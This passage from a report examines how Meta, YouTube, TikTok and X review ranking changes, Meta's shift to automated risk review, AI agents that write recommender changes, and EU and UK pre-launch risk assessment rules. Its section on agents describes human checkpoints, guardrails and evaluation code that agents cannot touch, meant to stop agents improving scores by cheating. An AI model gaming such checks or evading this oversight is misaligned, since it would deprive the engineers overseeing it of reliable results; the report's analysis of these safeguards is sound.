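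Once news organisations had called the election, Twitter ended one of its emergency measures, the click-through warnings on prominent misleading posts, but continued to demote posts that carried its milder labels. It estimated that this demotion cut views of the affected posts and hashtags by 40% in election week and by about 80% by mid-December.

### Demotions that stopped working

A safeguard can also stop working without anyone deciding to remove it. In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes an internal report that traced the surge to a software fault. The system was failing to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false stories, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. It also failed to demote some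 probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible risks. Meta spokesman Joe Osborne confirmed the fault but said it had caused only small, temporary increases in internal measures. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) quotes him as saying it affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts are never eligible for demotion.

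Both descriptions can be accurate. Half of all views may have passed through ranking software that could fail, while only a few were of posts it should have demoted. If such posts normally get 0.2% of views, a 30% rise takes their share to 0.26%. That hardly changes the average feed, but it gives the people who spread false stories almost a third more views. The evidence for this case is among the strongest in this report because the company confirmed on the record what a leaked document described.

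The fault had entered the software in 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years, so an A/B test of the original change would have found nothing. Engineers discovered the problem only when misinformation surged. A simpler safeguard would be to take a sample of posts that should lose half their score and check every day that they do. This would not require experimenting on users or judging whether a post is harmful.

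Facebook had a similar failure earlier, before the 2020 election. It gives groups strikes when their members break the rules, and disables groups that receive enough of them. In an internal update that October, Ryan Beiermeister, who oversaw work on abusive groups, reported that a software fault had for months prevented strikes for violence and incitement. After engineers fixed it, more than 10,000 groups received strikes and Facebook disabled over 500 of them. A review that counts strikes during such a fault will underestimate the platform's problems.

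### Warnings inside Facebook

Documents in the committee's draft record several warnings about Facebook groups before the 2020 election. In August, staff told Rosen that harmful political groups "grow faster than our integrity systems can handle". On 2 September, a data scientist wrote to him that Facebook's systems could not catch even a small fraction of the hate, violence and misinformation on the platform, and proposed that Facebook stop recommending groups altogether until after the election.

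Facebook acted on part of this warning. Within about six weeks it introduced its 21-day waiting period for new groups and then stopped recommending civic groups in the United States. It was right to begin with new groups, because the software that identified civic groups performed poorly on those less than two or three weeks old. In at least some tests, the software missed up to 35% of the groups it should have found.

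The proposal to limit invitations met more resistance. Andy O'Connell, then head of product policy and strategy, recalled in an email an earlier case in which 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups that spread misinformation about vaccines. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had been a "hard 'no'" on limiting those users, but O'Connell could not remember why. His email is good evidence that Sandberg had refused the idea before, but it can't establish whether she had seen any estimate of the harm, because it is only his recollection of her decision. Facebook did adopt a limit for the election and withdrew it on 16 December.

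After the vote, Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of civic integrity, asked for a working group to study the flood of posts that denied the election result. He thought the problem could be as severe as Russian interference in 2016. According to Chakrabarti, his manager, Rosen, refused and said that even studying it would "just create momentum and expectation for action". Chakrabarti had a grievance, as he wrote this in feedback about Rosen to the personnel department after the company had broken up his team. But Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's work on dangerous organisations, told the committee that he did not recall any such study before 6 January.

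In his complaint, Chakrabarti reported that Rosen had told him he needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams to meet expectations. Any employee whose job is to object to launches will cause some drama, so appraising them this way discourages objections without anyone having to overrule them.

### What the courts have heard

US courts have begun to hear evidence about how Meta treated warnings about children. In August 2026, a trial opened before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in which US states sought billions of dollars in damages (Associated Press, *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability*, 2026). Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that a lawyer for more than two dozen states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to mental health and of putting profits before safety in a long effort to hook children. Meta defended its safety practices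 as best-in-class. Two days later, Euronews' *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial* (2026) reported that a witness supported the states' account.

The jury never ruled on these allegations because Meta settled on 26 August, agreeing to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reports that the agreement settled the claims of 47 states. Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, calls the changes sweeping. The sum suggests that Meta saw a real danger of losing, but the settlement doesn't establish which accusations were true. Meta settled before Zuckerberg was due to give evidence (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so the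 states lost their chance to question him in front of the jury about what he had known.

New Mexico has won a larger sum from Meta, $25 billion, but in a privacy case over Cambridge Analytica that has little bearing on how the company reviews recommendations. Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Meta Had A Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams* lists that order alongside an NPR report on court records showing that TikTok executives failed to act on staff warnings about child safety.

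### Skipped reviews and overruled ones

If a company skips a review, nobody has estimated the harm before release, whereas executives who overrule a review have an estimate, or at least a warning, and decide that something else matters more. The Musk boost appears to have skipped review. Zuckerberg clearly overruled a review when he weakened Sparing Sharing, and Sandberg probably did so when she refused to limit invitations. Facebook did review the withdrawal of its 2020 emergency measures, but its evidence could not show whether withdrawing them would cause harm. For Reels, Motyl's documents describe the harm after launch but do not show whether anyone had predicted it.

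Outsiders can discover overruled reviews more easily than skipped ones, because someone may leak the written warning or have to hand it over to a court. A skipped review leaves no such record, so skipped reviews are probably underrepresented among the known cases. This also gives companies a reason not to study harms, since an executive who rejects a study may later have to explain the decision, while one who never orders it can truthfully say that there was no evidence. If Chakrabarti correctly reported the words of Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, Rosen had understood this by the end of 2020.

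## Automated risk review at Meta

Until 2025, product teams at Meta needed approval from human risk assessors before releasing an update to the company's billions of users. The assessors considered whether the change might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading and toxic content. That spring, Meta began giving most of this work to software and to the product teams themselves. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* described the new system in May 2025, based on internal documents. The system covers both the integrity review and the privacy review that the FTC's orders require, and Meta now calls the combined programme Risk Review.

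### From assessors to a questionnaire

A product team now fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases it then receives an "instant decision", as an internal slide called it, which lists the risk areas and the requirements the team has to meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met them. Human review is no longer the default, though people still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk or those where the team wants more feedback. According to NPR, the product team decides whether to ask for human review.

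Meta has not published the questionnaire, so outsiders can't tell how a change such as raising the weight of a comment from 1 to 15 would be assessed. If it asks whether the change collects new data, is aimed at children or puts recommendations in a new place, the engineer could truthfully answer no each time, and the instant decision might contain no requirements. The result would be different if there were a rule that any large increase in a weight requires a check of the posts that would gain reach. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the people who wrote the questions were thinking about ranking or mainly about personal data.

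### How much the software decides

According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. NPR wrote that this would include critical updates to Meta's algorithms, and that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas such as youth risk, AI safety and integrity. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues".

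Both accounts could be accurate, because 90% of assessments may carry much less than 90% of the risk. Meta's privacy reviewers alone handled about 1,400 items a month, and most of those must have been minor. But in the new system, the judgement that a change is low-risk starts from the product team's own answers. Facebook's engineers could easily have described the 2018 points for comments, for example, as an adjustment to existing weights.

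Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to what he called "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said staff had looked at the decisions they were already making and worked out which ones they could write down in advance. His example was human-written rules on deleting data, which software could apply to a new product before a final human review. Issues that the rules don't address go to people. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would begin with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

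Much of this dispute is about what counts as a decision. People decide when they write a rule, and software then applies it to a change that risk assessors may never have looked at. Sherman is right that this differs from asking a language model whether a launch seems safe. It also suits privacy fairly well, since a rule can limit how long a product keeps a user's location. Rules about ranking are harder to write in advance, because the harm from a new weight for comments depends on what people post and argue about in each country.

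Meta gave a fuller account in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product. He wrote that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy, and that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default". Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. If experts checked every one, manual review would still be the default, so they presumably check a sample, or only certain kinds of project.

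Besides applying written rules, the software Protti describes fills in parts of the paperwork, scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code, suggests remedies, and monitors whether protections keep working after launch. The early scanning and the monitoring could improve on the old process. For instance, a one-off approval before launch could not have caught the 2021 fault in Facebook's demotions.

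### Fewer reviewers, and separate oversight in Europe

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. In a memo quoted in GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*, Protti told staff that because of automation "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". The memo did not give the number of jobs cut. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), drawing on New York Times reporting, says that more than 100 people lost their jobs, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

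Meta called the cuts to its reviewers a normal result of a maturing programme. Whether the cuts weakened the review depends on how many reviewers remain and how many projects still reach them, and Meta has published neither figure. The cuts do make automation harder to reverse, because Meta would need experienced reviewers to take the work back if an audit found that the software was missing serious risks.

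The EU may be a partial exception. An internal announcement said that decisions and oversight for products and user data there would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. EU law also requires Meta to assess risks to users and society, which gives the company a reason to be more careful in Europe. But the announcement doesn't commit Meta to having a person examine each change. If staff in Ireland stopped a ranking change intended for the whole world, people elsewhere might benefit too, unless Meta released it everywhere except the EU.

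### The mistakes each system invites

Zvika Krieger, director of responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, told NPR that self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, he said, and Meta does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. It does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch, so they can save time by answering the questionnaire carelessly and not asking for a human review. Krieger's own kind of work was at stake, but these incentives can affect even teams acting in good faith.

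In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, go further, arguing that AI only repeats patterns, so it cannot identify a new risk and will copy the standard Meta used in approving harmful products. The claim that AI cannot identify a new risk is too strong. A current language model given the 2018 points system could very plausibly warn that hostile comments would earn 30 points each, much as a Facebook employee did at the time. The claim that AI will copy Meta's standard is more convincing, and it applies even if Sherman is right that people wrote all the rules. By his account, they based the rules on decisions Meta was already making, so if reviewers had been too lenient about ranking changes, the rules would be too.

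Human review also has weaknesses. Two assessors may judge the same change differently, and someone with dozens of forms to read will skim some. A former employee told NPR that outside scrutiny of Meta's launches "regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously". Those launches had gone through the old process, although the former employee was criticising the move to faster reviews. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, supported more automation because "humans can only do so much", provided that people check it.

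Software with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same form every time. This removes the inconsistency, but it also means that a bad rule affects every launch it covers, whereas a tired assessor's mistake affects one. (A bad rule is easier to correct, once someone notices.)

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the two systems compare. Suppose Meta reviews 20,000 changes a year and 200 carry a serious risk. If assessors have to look at all 20,000, they are rushed and recognise 80% of the risky ones. If software handles 18,000 and refers 2,000 to assessors, they have more time for each and recognise 90% of the risky ones they see.

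| | Risky changes that reach a person | Recognised | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Software refers 70% of risky changes | 140 | 126 | 74 |
| Software refers 95% of risky changes | 190 | 171 | 29 |

Automation becomes the better option here once the software refers more than about 89% of the risky changes to a person. (The threshold would be lower if the automatic requirements prevented some harms without anyone's attention.) So the most useful figure Meta could publish is the share of seriously risky changes that its software refers. High overall accuracy would be little evidence that this share is high, because software that called all 20,000 changes safe would be right 99% of the time.

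If the people doing the "double-checking" in Protti's account find the software's work correct 98 times out of 100, they will probably read the next hundred forms less carefully. Meta could measure this by including a few forms with known mistakes and counting how many the checkers catch.

### What Meta has published about accuracy

Protti wrote in his October memo that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", and in March 2026 he again described the reviews as faster and more accurate. He gave no error rate in either statement and did not compare the software with the assessors it replaced. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. It has not said who does the audits, how many decisions they cover or what they have found.

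A small audit that found no serious mistakes would be weak evidence that the system works. If the software refers 70% of risky changes, 60 of the 18,000 it handles alone are risky, or one in 300. An auditor with perfect judgement who re-examined 100 of the 18,000 at random would still find no serious mistake about 72% of the time. An audit of 1,000 would find about three on average.

Meta has set out a clearer standard for the AI that moderates posts. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, it says that every model must meet specific accuracy benchmarks before deployment and that it keeps evaluating the model afterwards. Moderation is easier to test, because people can label a post the same day. But Meta could test its risk review software on past ranking changes, since it knows the results of more than a decade of them. It could fill in the questionnaire for some that turned out badly,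 as their engineers would have done before launch, and count how many the software refers to a person. Meta has not published the results of any such test.

### Agents that write ranking changes

Companies have also automated the work of changing their recommenders. An AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to carry out long, multi-step tasks, can now suggest a change, write the code, train the new model and read the results.

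*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at YouTube run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers do the work. Some agents rewrite the reward, the formula that sets what the ranking model maximises. An agent can now propose overnight the sort of new objective that executives used to announce. One agent searched user logs for behaviour that predicts engagement and added a signal of whether a person is actively engaging with the site. In live tests, the new formula improved the main measure for the part of YouTube where it was tested by 0.17%.

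Meta has built similar agents for advertising. Meta (2026) reported that, in the first trials of its Ranking Engineer Agent, engineers using it made five proposals in the time they had previously needed for one, and three engineers covered eight models, which would previously have required sixteen engineers. The agent works only on ad-ranking models. Meta has not described an equivalent for its feeds, though it plans to extend the approach to new areas.

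More proposals mean more work for reviewers. If one experiment in 50 contained a harm that review ought to catch, a team running ten experiments a week would produce one such case every five weeks, and a team running 100 would produce two a week. If the number of human reviewers stayed the same, they would have a tenth of the time for each change. This is probably the best argument for automating part of the review, whether or not Meta did it well.

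### Safeguards in the published systems

At YouTube, people supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics, but an agent chooses which candidates to test on live users and starts the tests. Some viewers can therefore get a new ranking before any engineer has examined it. The agent's prompt contains guardrails, such as an instruction to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%, but Wang and colleagues do not name the metrics. A limit in a prompt is also weaker than one in ordinary code because a language model can misread it.

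NetEase, a Chinese internet company, gives its agents less freedom. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system for the company's gaming-community app in which engineers choose the candidates for A/B tests and a human launch review decides on full release. Ordinary code, not the language model, reads the metrics and enforces the guardrails, and a candidate that violates a guardrail fails however much it improves the main score. The logs contain 1,586 completed evaluations, and nine launch reviews recorded gains with real users. *AutoLR* doesn't report any measure of hate speech or misinformation, so its guardrails may not cover them. The same is true of *AgentX* (2026), in which agents had to raise watch time while keeping guardrails on user experience stable.

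Zhang and colleagues also identify a failure they call the KEEP ratchet. When a change scores slightly better offline, the system keeps it and builds the next change on top. Some of these gains are luck, but the system keeps those changes too, so the recorded score only goes up. The version a reviewer is asked to approve may therefore include dozens of earlier edits that did nothing useful, any of which could have made the feed slightly worse in ways nobody measured.

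Disney's streaming services use AI agents to look for faults in their recommendations. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a language model that judged whether recommendations suited the user in about 97,000 viewing sessions on one service and 102,000 on another. Other agents grouped the failures, suggested possible causes and proposed code to fix them. The agents can read production data but not alter it, they edit only an isolated copy of the code, and a named engineer is responsible for every change that ships. In an early run, an agent cited 904 session identifiers that did not exist, and software now removes any that are not in the data. Two plausible fixes for the largest problem brought no measurable gain in offline tests.

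*AURA* comes closest to a search for harm, since its categories include age-inappropriate suggestions. But it sets severity by how common a failure is, so age-inappropriate suggestions ranked as "low" on one service, with 76 sessions. Kim and colleagues recognised this problem and exempted safety categories from the rule that drops rare ones. The judging cost about a third of a cent per session, so a company could judge a million sessions in each group of an A/B test for roughly $7,000. But the judge would need a different question, and nobody has yet checked its verdicts against a proper human audit. False alarms would also be a problem for harms as rare as hate speech.

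In *Try Before You Evolve*, Huang, Feng and Wu (2026) describe RecRSI, an agent that proposes three edits to a recommender's training code, tries each one briefly, and fully trains the most promising. It keeps the edit if the items people actually chose next appear higher in the ranking. The agent can't touch the evaluation code, automatic checks reject forbidden operations, and the system uses data from one set of users to pick the edit and data from another to decide whether to keep it. These safeguards make it harder to improve the ranking score by cheating or luck, but the system doesn't measure harm. That matters little for the public shopping and music data used in the paper, but would matter a great deal for a news feed.

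Meta's newer advertising system has a human checkpoint after every stage. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, report that its agent sometimes called functions that did not exist or promoted a change based on a single training run. An engineer then revises the agent's final proposal and sends it through "the standard review process", but Gao and colleagues don't say whether that includes Risk Review. If it does, software may write a change, fill in part of the form describing it, and make the first assessment of that form. An error in the description could then pass through all three steps unless the review software also reads the code or a person notices.

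## Legal duties to assess risk before launch

Meta's own rules determine which of its changes a person reviews. The EU, the UK and China also require large platforms to assess certain changes before release, and their regulators can penalise companies that don't. None of these laws mentions ranking weights, so companies often have to work out for themselves whether a ranking change is covered.

### The EU procedure

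The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its strictest duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks, meaning risks to users and society from a service's design, operation or use. They must do this at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

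An assessment has to cover illegal content, fundamental rights, public debate and elections, public security, gender-based violence, health, minors and wellbeing. False posts that break no law therefore count if they could affect an election or public health. The company has to consider how likely and how severe each risk is, and whether the design of its recommender system influences it. The legal text published by the Council of the EU also requires companies to consider regional and linguistic differences, so an assessment should reveal whether a platform lacks a hate speech classifier for an EU language. But Article 34 covers only risks within the EU, so it would not apply to a ranking change that endangered people in Ethiopia but nobody in the EU.

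Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, and lists testing and adapting the recommender as one option. The company doesn't need permission to launch.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a very large online platform must keep the documents supporting its risk assessments for at least three years and provide them to the European Commission or the national regulator on request. These would presumably include the results of any A/B test that informed an assessment. The DSA also gives platforms less reason to avoid studying harms, because failing to assess them properly is itself a breach.

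Independent auditors check compliance every year at the company's expense. The EU's audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, require them to examine how the company decided which functionalities were likely to have a critical impact, whether it chose correctly, and whether it assessed those functionalities properly. The auditors' opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or explain why it won't. Because audits are yearly and the company has three months after each one to publish the report, the public usually reads about a launch long after it happened. The company may leave confidential passages out of the published report.

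According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the Commission shares enforcement of the DSA with national regulators. When the Commission suspects that a very large platform has broken the rules, it opens proceedings and may issue preliminary findings. The company can then read the case file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case.

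### Whether a new ranking has a "critical impact"

The DSA does not define "functionality" or "critical impact". The DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* points out that Article 34's risk categories are also broad and leave a lot of room for interpretation.

A large ranking change should count as a functionality, even if it gives users nothing new to do. A company could argue that the term covers only things users can do, such as talking to a chatbot, and so excludes a new weight for comments. But Article 34 lists the recommender's design as a factor in systemic risk, and it would be odd if a company had to assess a new button in advance but not a new objective for the whole feed. Facebook's 2018 change to meaningful social interactions would very probably have required an assessment before launch if the DSA had existed, since executives announced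 it as a change to what people would see and do on the platform.

Most ranking changes are much smaller. The weight X gives to a "not interested" tap rose by 29% over about four months, but the individual adjustments would hardly count as critical. The same is true of small weekly changes, even if a year of them did a lot of harm in total. The annual assessment should catch that total, but only if the company measures it, for instance with a holdout.

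It is also unclear whether an A/B test counts as deployment. A test on 1% of a service's 100 million users exposes a million people to the change. If deployment begins with the test, the company has to write its assessment before it has any results from live users. If deployment begins with the full release, the test results can inform the assessment, but the assessment comes too late to protect the people in the test. A sensible reading would require a short assessment based on offline evaluation before the test and a fuller one before release.

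### What the assessments and audits contain

TikTok's 2025 assessment shows how little these documents may reveal about ranking. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how the assessment treats "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for long runs of similar videos that can affect wellbeing even when each video follows the rules. TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see. But it gave a single set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated their severity as medium-high, their probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its protections as medium.

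The main protection is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to stop the feed from recommending similar videos on a sensitive theme one after another. TikTok did not say how much repetition the models allow. To support its medium rating, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so the removal figures are not evidence of whether it works.

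The European Commission also sees gaps in Meta's assessments. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission considers that Meta identified the risk but that it remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. Advertising is a separate system from the feed, but a company could also repeat the same paragraph about ranking every year.

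*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in how auditors had checked duties on recommender transparency and advertising. It did not examine the audits of risk assessments.

The auditors followed a general standard that uses techniques from financial auditing: inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching staff carry out procedures. These techniques work better for a payment system, where a control that functions today will normally function next month, than for a feed that engineers change every week. A company could do well in such an audit even if its launch review approved every change, as long as it kept perfect records.

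Solarova and colleagues also warn against relying on a platform's own explanations. They cite research finding that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They propose creating simulated users and recording what the recommender shows them, much as Facebook's researcher did with Carol Smith's account. The EU's audit rules allow such tests, but require auditors to test the algorithms directly only if they have reasonable doubts after examining the company's controls and data, or consider this necessary.

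### TikTok Lite and Grok

The Commission first enforced the pre-launch duty against TikTok Lite, a version of the app released in France and Spain in April 2024. Adults could earn points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have made before launch. When TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. It then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one. The Commission made this commitment binding in August 2024 and closed the case.

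The case took 105 days and ended without a fine. It was quick partly because the Commission could start by checking whether TikTok had a written risk assessment. The rewards also attracted attention because they were a visible new feature with an obvious link to compulsive use. A new ranking weight would not have done so, even if it had increased viewing by the same amount.

The Commission returned to the pre-launch duty in January 2026, after users of X had asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an investigation into whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. The investigation also covers whether X assessed these functions before deploying them and sent the assessment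 to the Commission. The Commission therefore expects to receive a pre-launch assessment without having to request it.

None of the three annual reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that X had no right to leave Grok out because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Her argument is persuasive, because Article 34 of the Act expressly covers related systems and people could use Grok from inside X. The investigation was still open when she wrote in early December 2026.

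On the same day in January, the Commission extended a case it had opened in December 2023 on how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the case now also covers X's Grok-based recommender. This extension matters more for ranking than the chatbot investigation does. X had announced that it was replacing the model behind its feed, and few ranking changes would be more likely to count as deploying a functionality with a critical impact.

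However, the Commission mentioned the missing pre-launch assessment only for Grok's functions. For the recommender, it referred more generally to X's duty to manage risk. The Commission may have had enough grounds without the narrower duty, but whether a ranking change triggers that duty remains untested. The January extension appears to be the latest step the Commission has announced in that case.

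### The findings on TikTok's feed

In its main TikTok investigation, opened in February 2024, the Commission examined assessments that the company did carry out. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out the preliminary findings of 6 February on the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. The Commission considers that TikTok failed to assess properly how these features could harm users, and that it disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how much time minors spend on it at night.

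Any company that runs A/B tests can easily measure both. The second is close to the number of sessions, which Facebook's executives watched in case a safety change reduced it. The Commission regards frequent opening of the app, which a growth team would count as success, as a possible symptom of harm. A reviewer who took the finding seriously would at least check whether an increase in sessions came from people who already opened the app dozens of times a day.

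The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks, phase out infinite scroll and adapt its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of revenue, which could be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for at most in 2025.

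On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time about TikTok's recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

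Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that dispersion does not work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. One official said the investigators had not needed access to the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which is understandable but means outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

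TikTok may have had much better evidence on dispersion than the removal figures in its assessment. Martin writes that an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, described a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American boy whose feed had repeatedly shown him videos about sadness and suicide before he killed himself in February 2022. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026.

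A control group of this kind lets a company measure how well a protection works, for example by comparing how often people in each group are shown five videos in a row on the same sensitive theme. But it leaves a tenth of users unprotected, possibly including those most at risk. A control group that goes without a safety measure therefore needs a stricter time limit than one that goes without a new sticker, and a company could exclude minors from it.

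Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. This would replace much of the ranking objective. It would help people who watch upsetting videos without wanting more of them, but it would do less for someone with an eating disorder who asks for weight-loss videos, so TikTok would still need to limit repetition.

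TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still contest them before a final decision. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reports that five preliminary findings in the proceedings against TikTok have so far had no far-reaching consequences for the company. The Commission has spent years trying to prove that an assessment was inadequate, whereas the TikTok Lite case took a few months. Meanwhile, TikTok has presumably changed the feed many times.

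### "Significant change" in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a similar trigger. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explains in its *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026) that a company must carry out a further assessment before making "any significant change" to a service's design or operation. The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient" and cover the effects of that particular change. Unlike the EU's strictest duties, this one also applies to small services.

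The UK law covers fewer kinds of harm. Companies must assess the risk that people encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content that is harmful to children. This includes most criminal hate speech but excludes most legal misinformation shown to adults. A ranking change that spread false but lawful claims about an election might therefore require an assessment in France but not in the UK.

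The Act does not define a significant change. Under Ofcom's risk assessment guidance, a change is more likely to be significant if it alters the risks a company has already identified, affects many users or a vulnerable group such as children, or makes existing safety measures less effective. These criteria are more helpful than the DSA's wording because a change to ranking weights can clearly meet them without adding a feature. But almost any change to a popular feed affects many users, so a company still has to decide how large the effect must be to count as significant.

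Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content also recommends that certain services collect safety data when they A/B test changes to a recommender on live users. The data should help them see whether a change would make users more likely to encounter illegal content. The measure applies to services that already run such tests and have a medium or high risk of at least two of the kinds of illegal content Ofcom lists.

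In effect, the measure calls for data on harm as well as engagement, which is more specific than anything in Article 34. But it doesn't set a margin like the one in the guardrail rule, so a company can find a small increase in harm and still release the change. Detecting rare harms would still require very large samples. Companies may also depart from the code if they can show that they meet the Act's duties in another way.

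In most cases a company submits its assessment only if Ofcom formally asks for it. Ofcom requested the first assessments in 2025 and reviewed more than 100, totalling over 10,000 pages. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that the regulator told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and that all 11 sent revised assessments or more information. Snapchat materially improved its assessment of illegal content after Ofcom's enforcement team took action. In April 2026 Ofcom demanded more than 70 further assessments, covering 43 services, by the end of July.

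Once Ofcom has placed them on a statutory register, some of the largest services will also have to publish summaries of their assessments and send Ofcom the assessments without being asked. A company that breaches its duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Ofcom's demand to end product testing on children

In March 2026 Ofcom wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube with four demands. Under the one it called "an end to product testing on children", the companies had to notify Ofcom that they had assessed the risk of significant updates before deploying them, as the law already required. This was narrower than the ban on A/B tests with child users that the wording suggests.

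Five of the six companies agreed to notify Ofcom whenever they update their risk assessments before a significant change. TikTok said only that it would notify Ofcom "where required", according to a note in Ofcom's May announcement (Ofcom, 2026). The Act does not generally require such notice, so TikTok promised little more than to obey the law. Ofcom said the commitments went "above and beyond" the companies' duties, which the law firm Slaughter and May called an interesting acknowledgement that Ofcom was adding to the law as written.

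Notice before launch would let Ofcom ask questions while a company can still change its plans. But the commitments don't let Ofcom block a launch, and they cover only changes that the company itself considers significant. If an engineer raises a ranking weight and nobody at the company considers the change significant, the company won't notify Ofcom.

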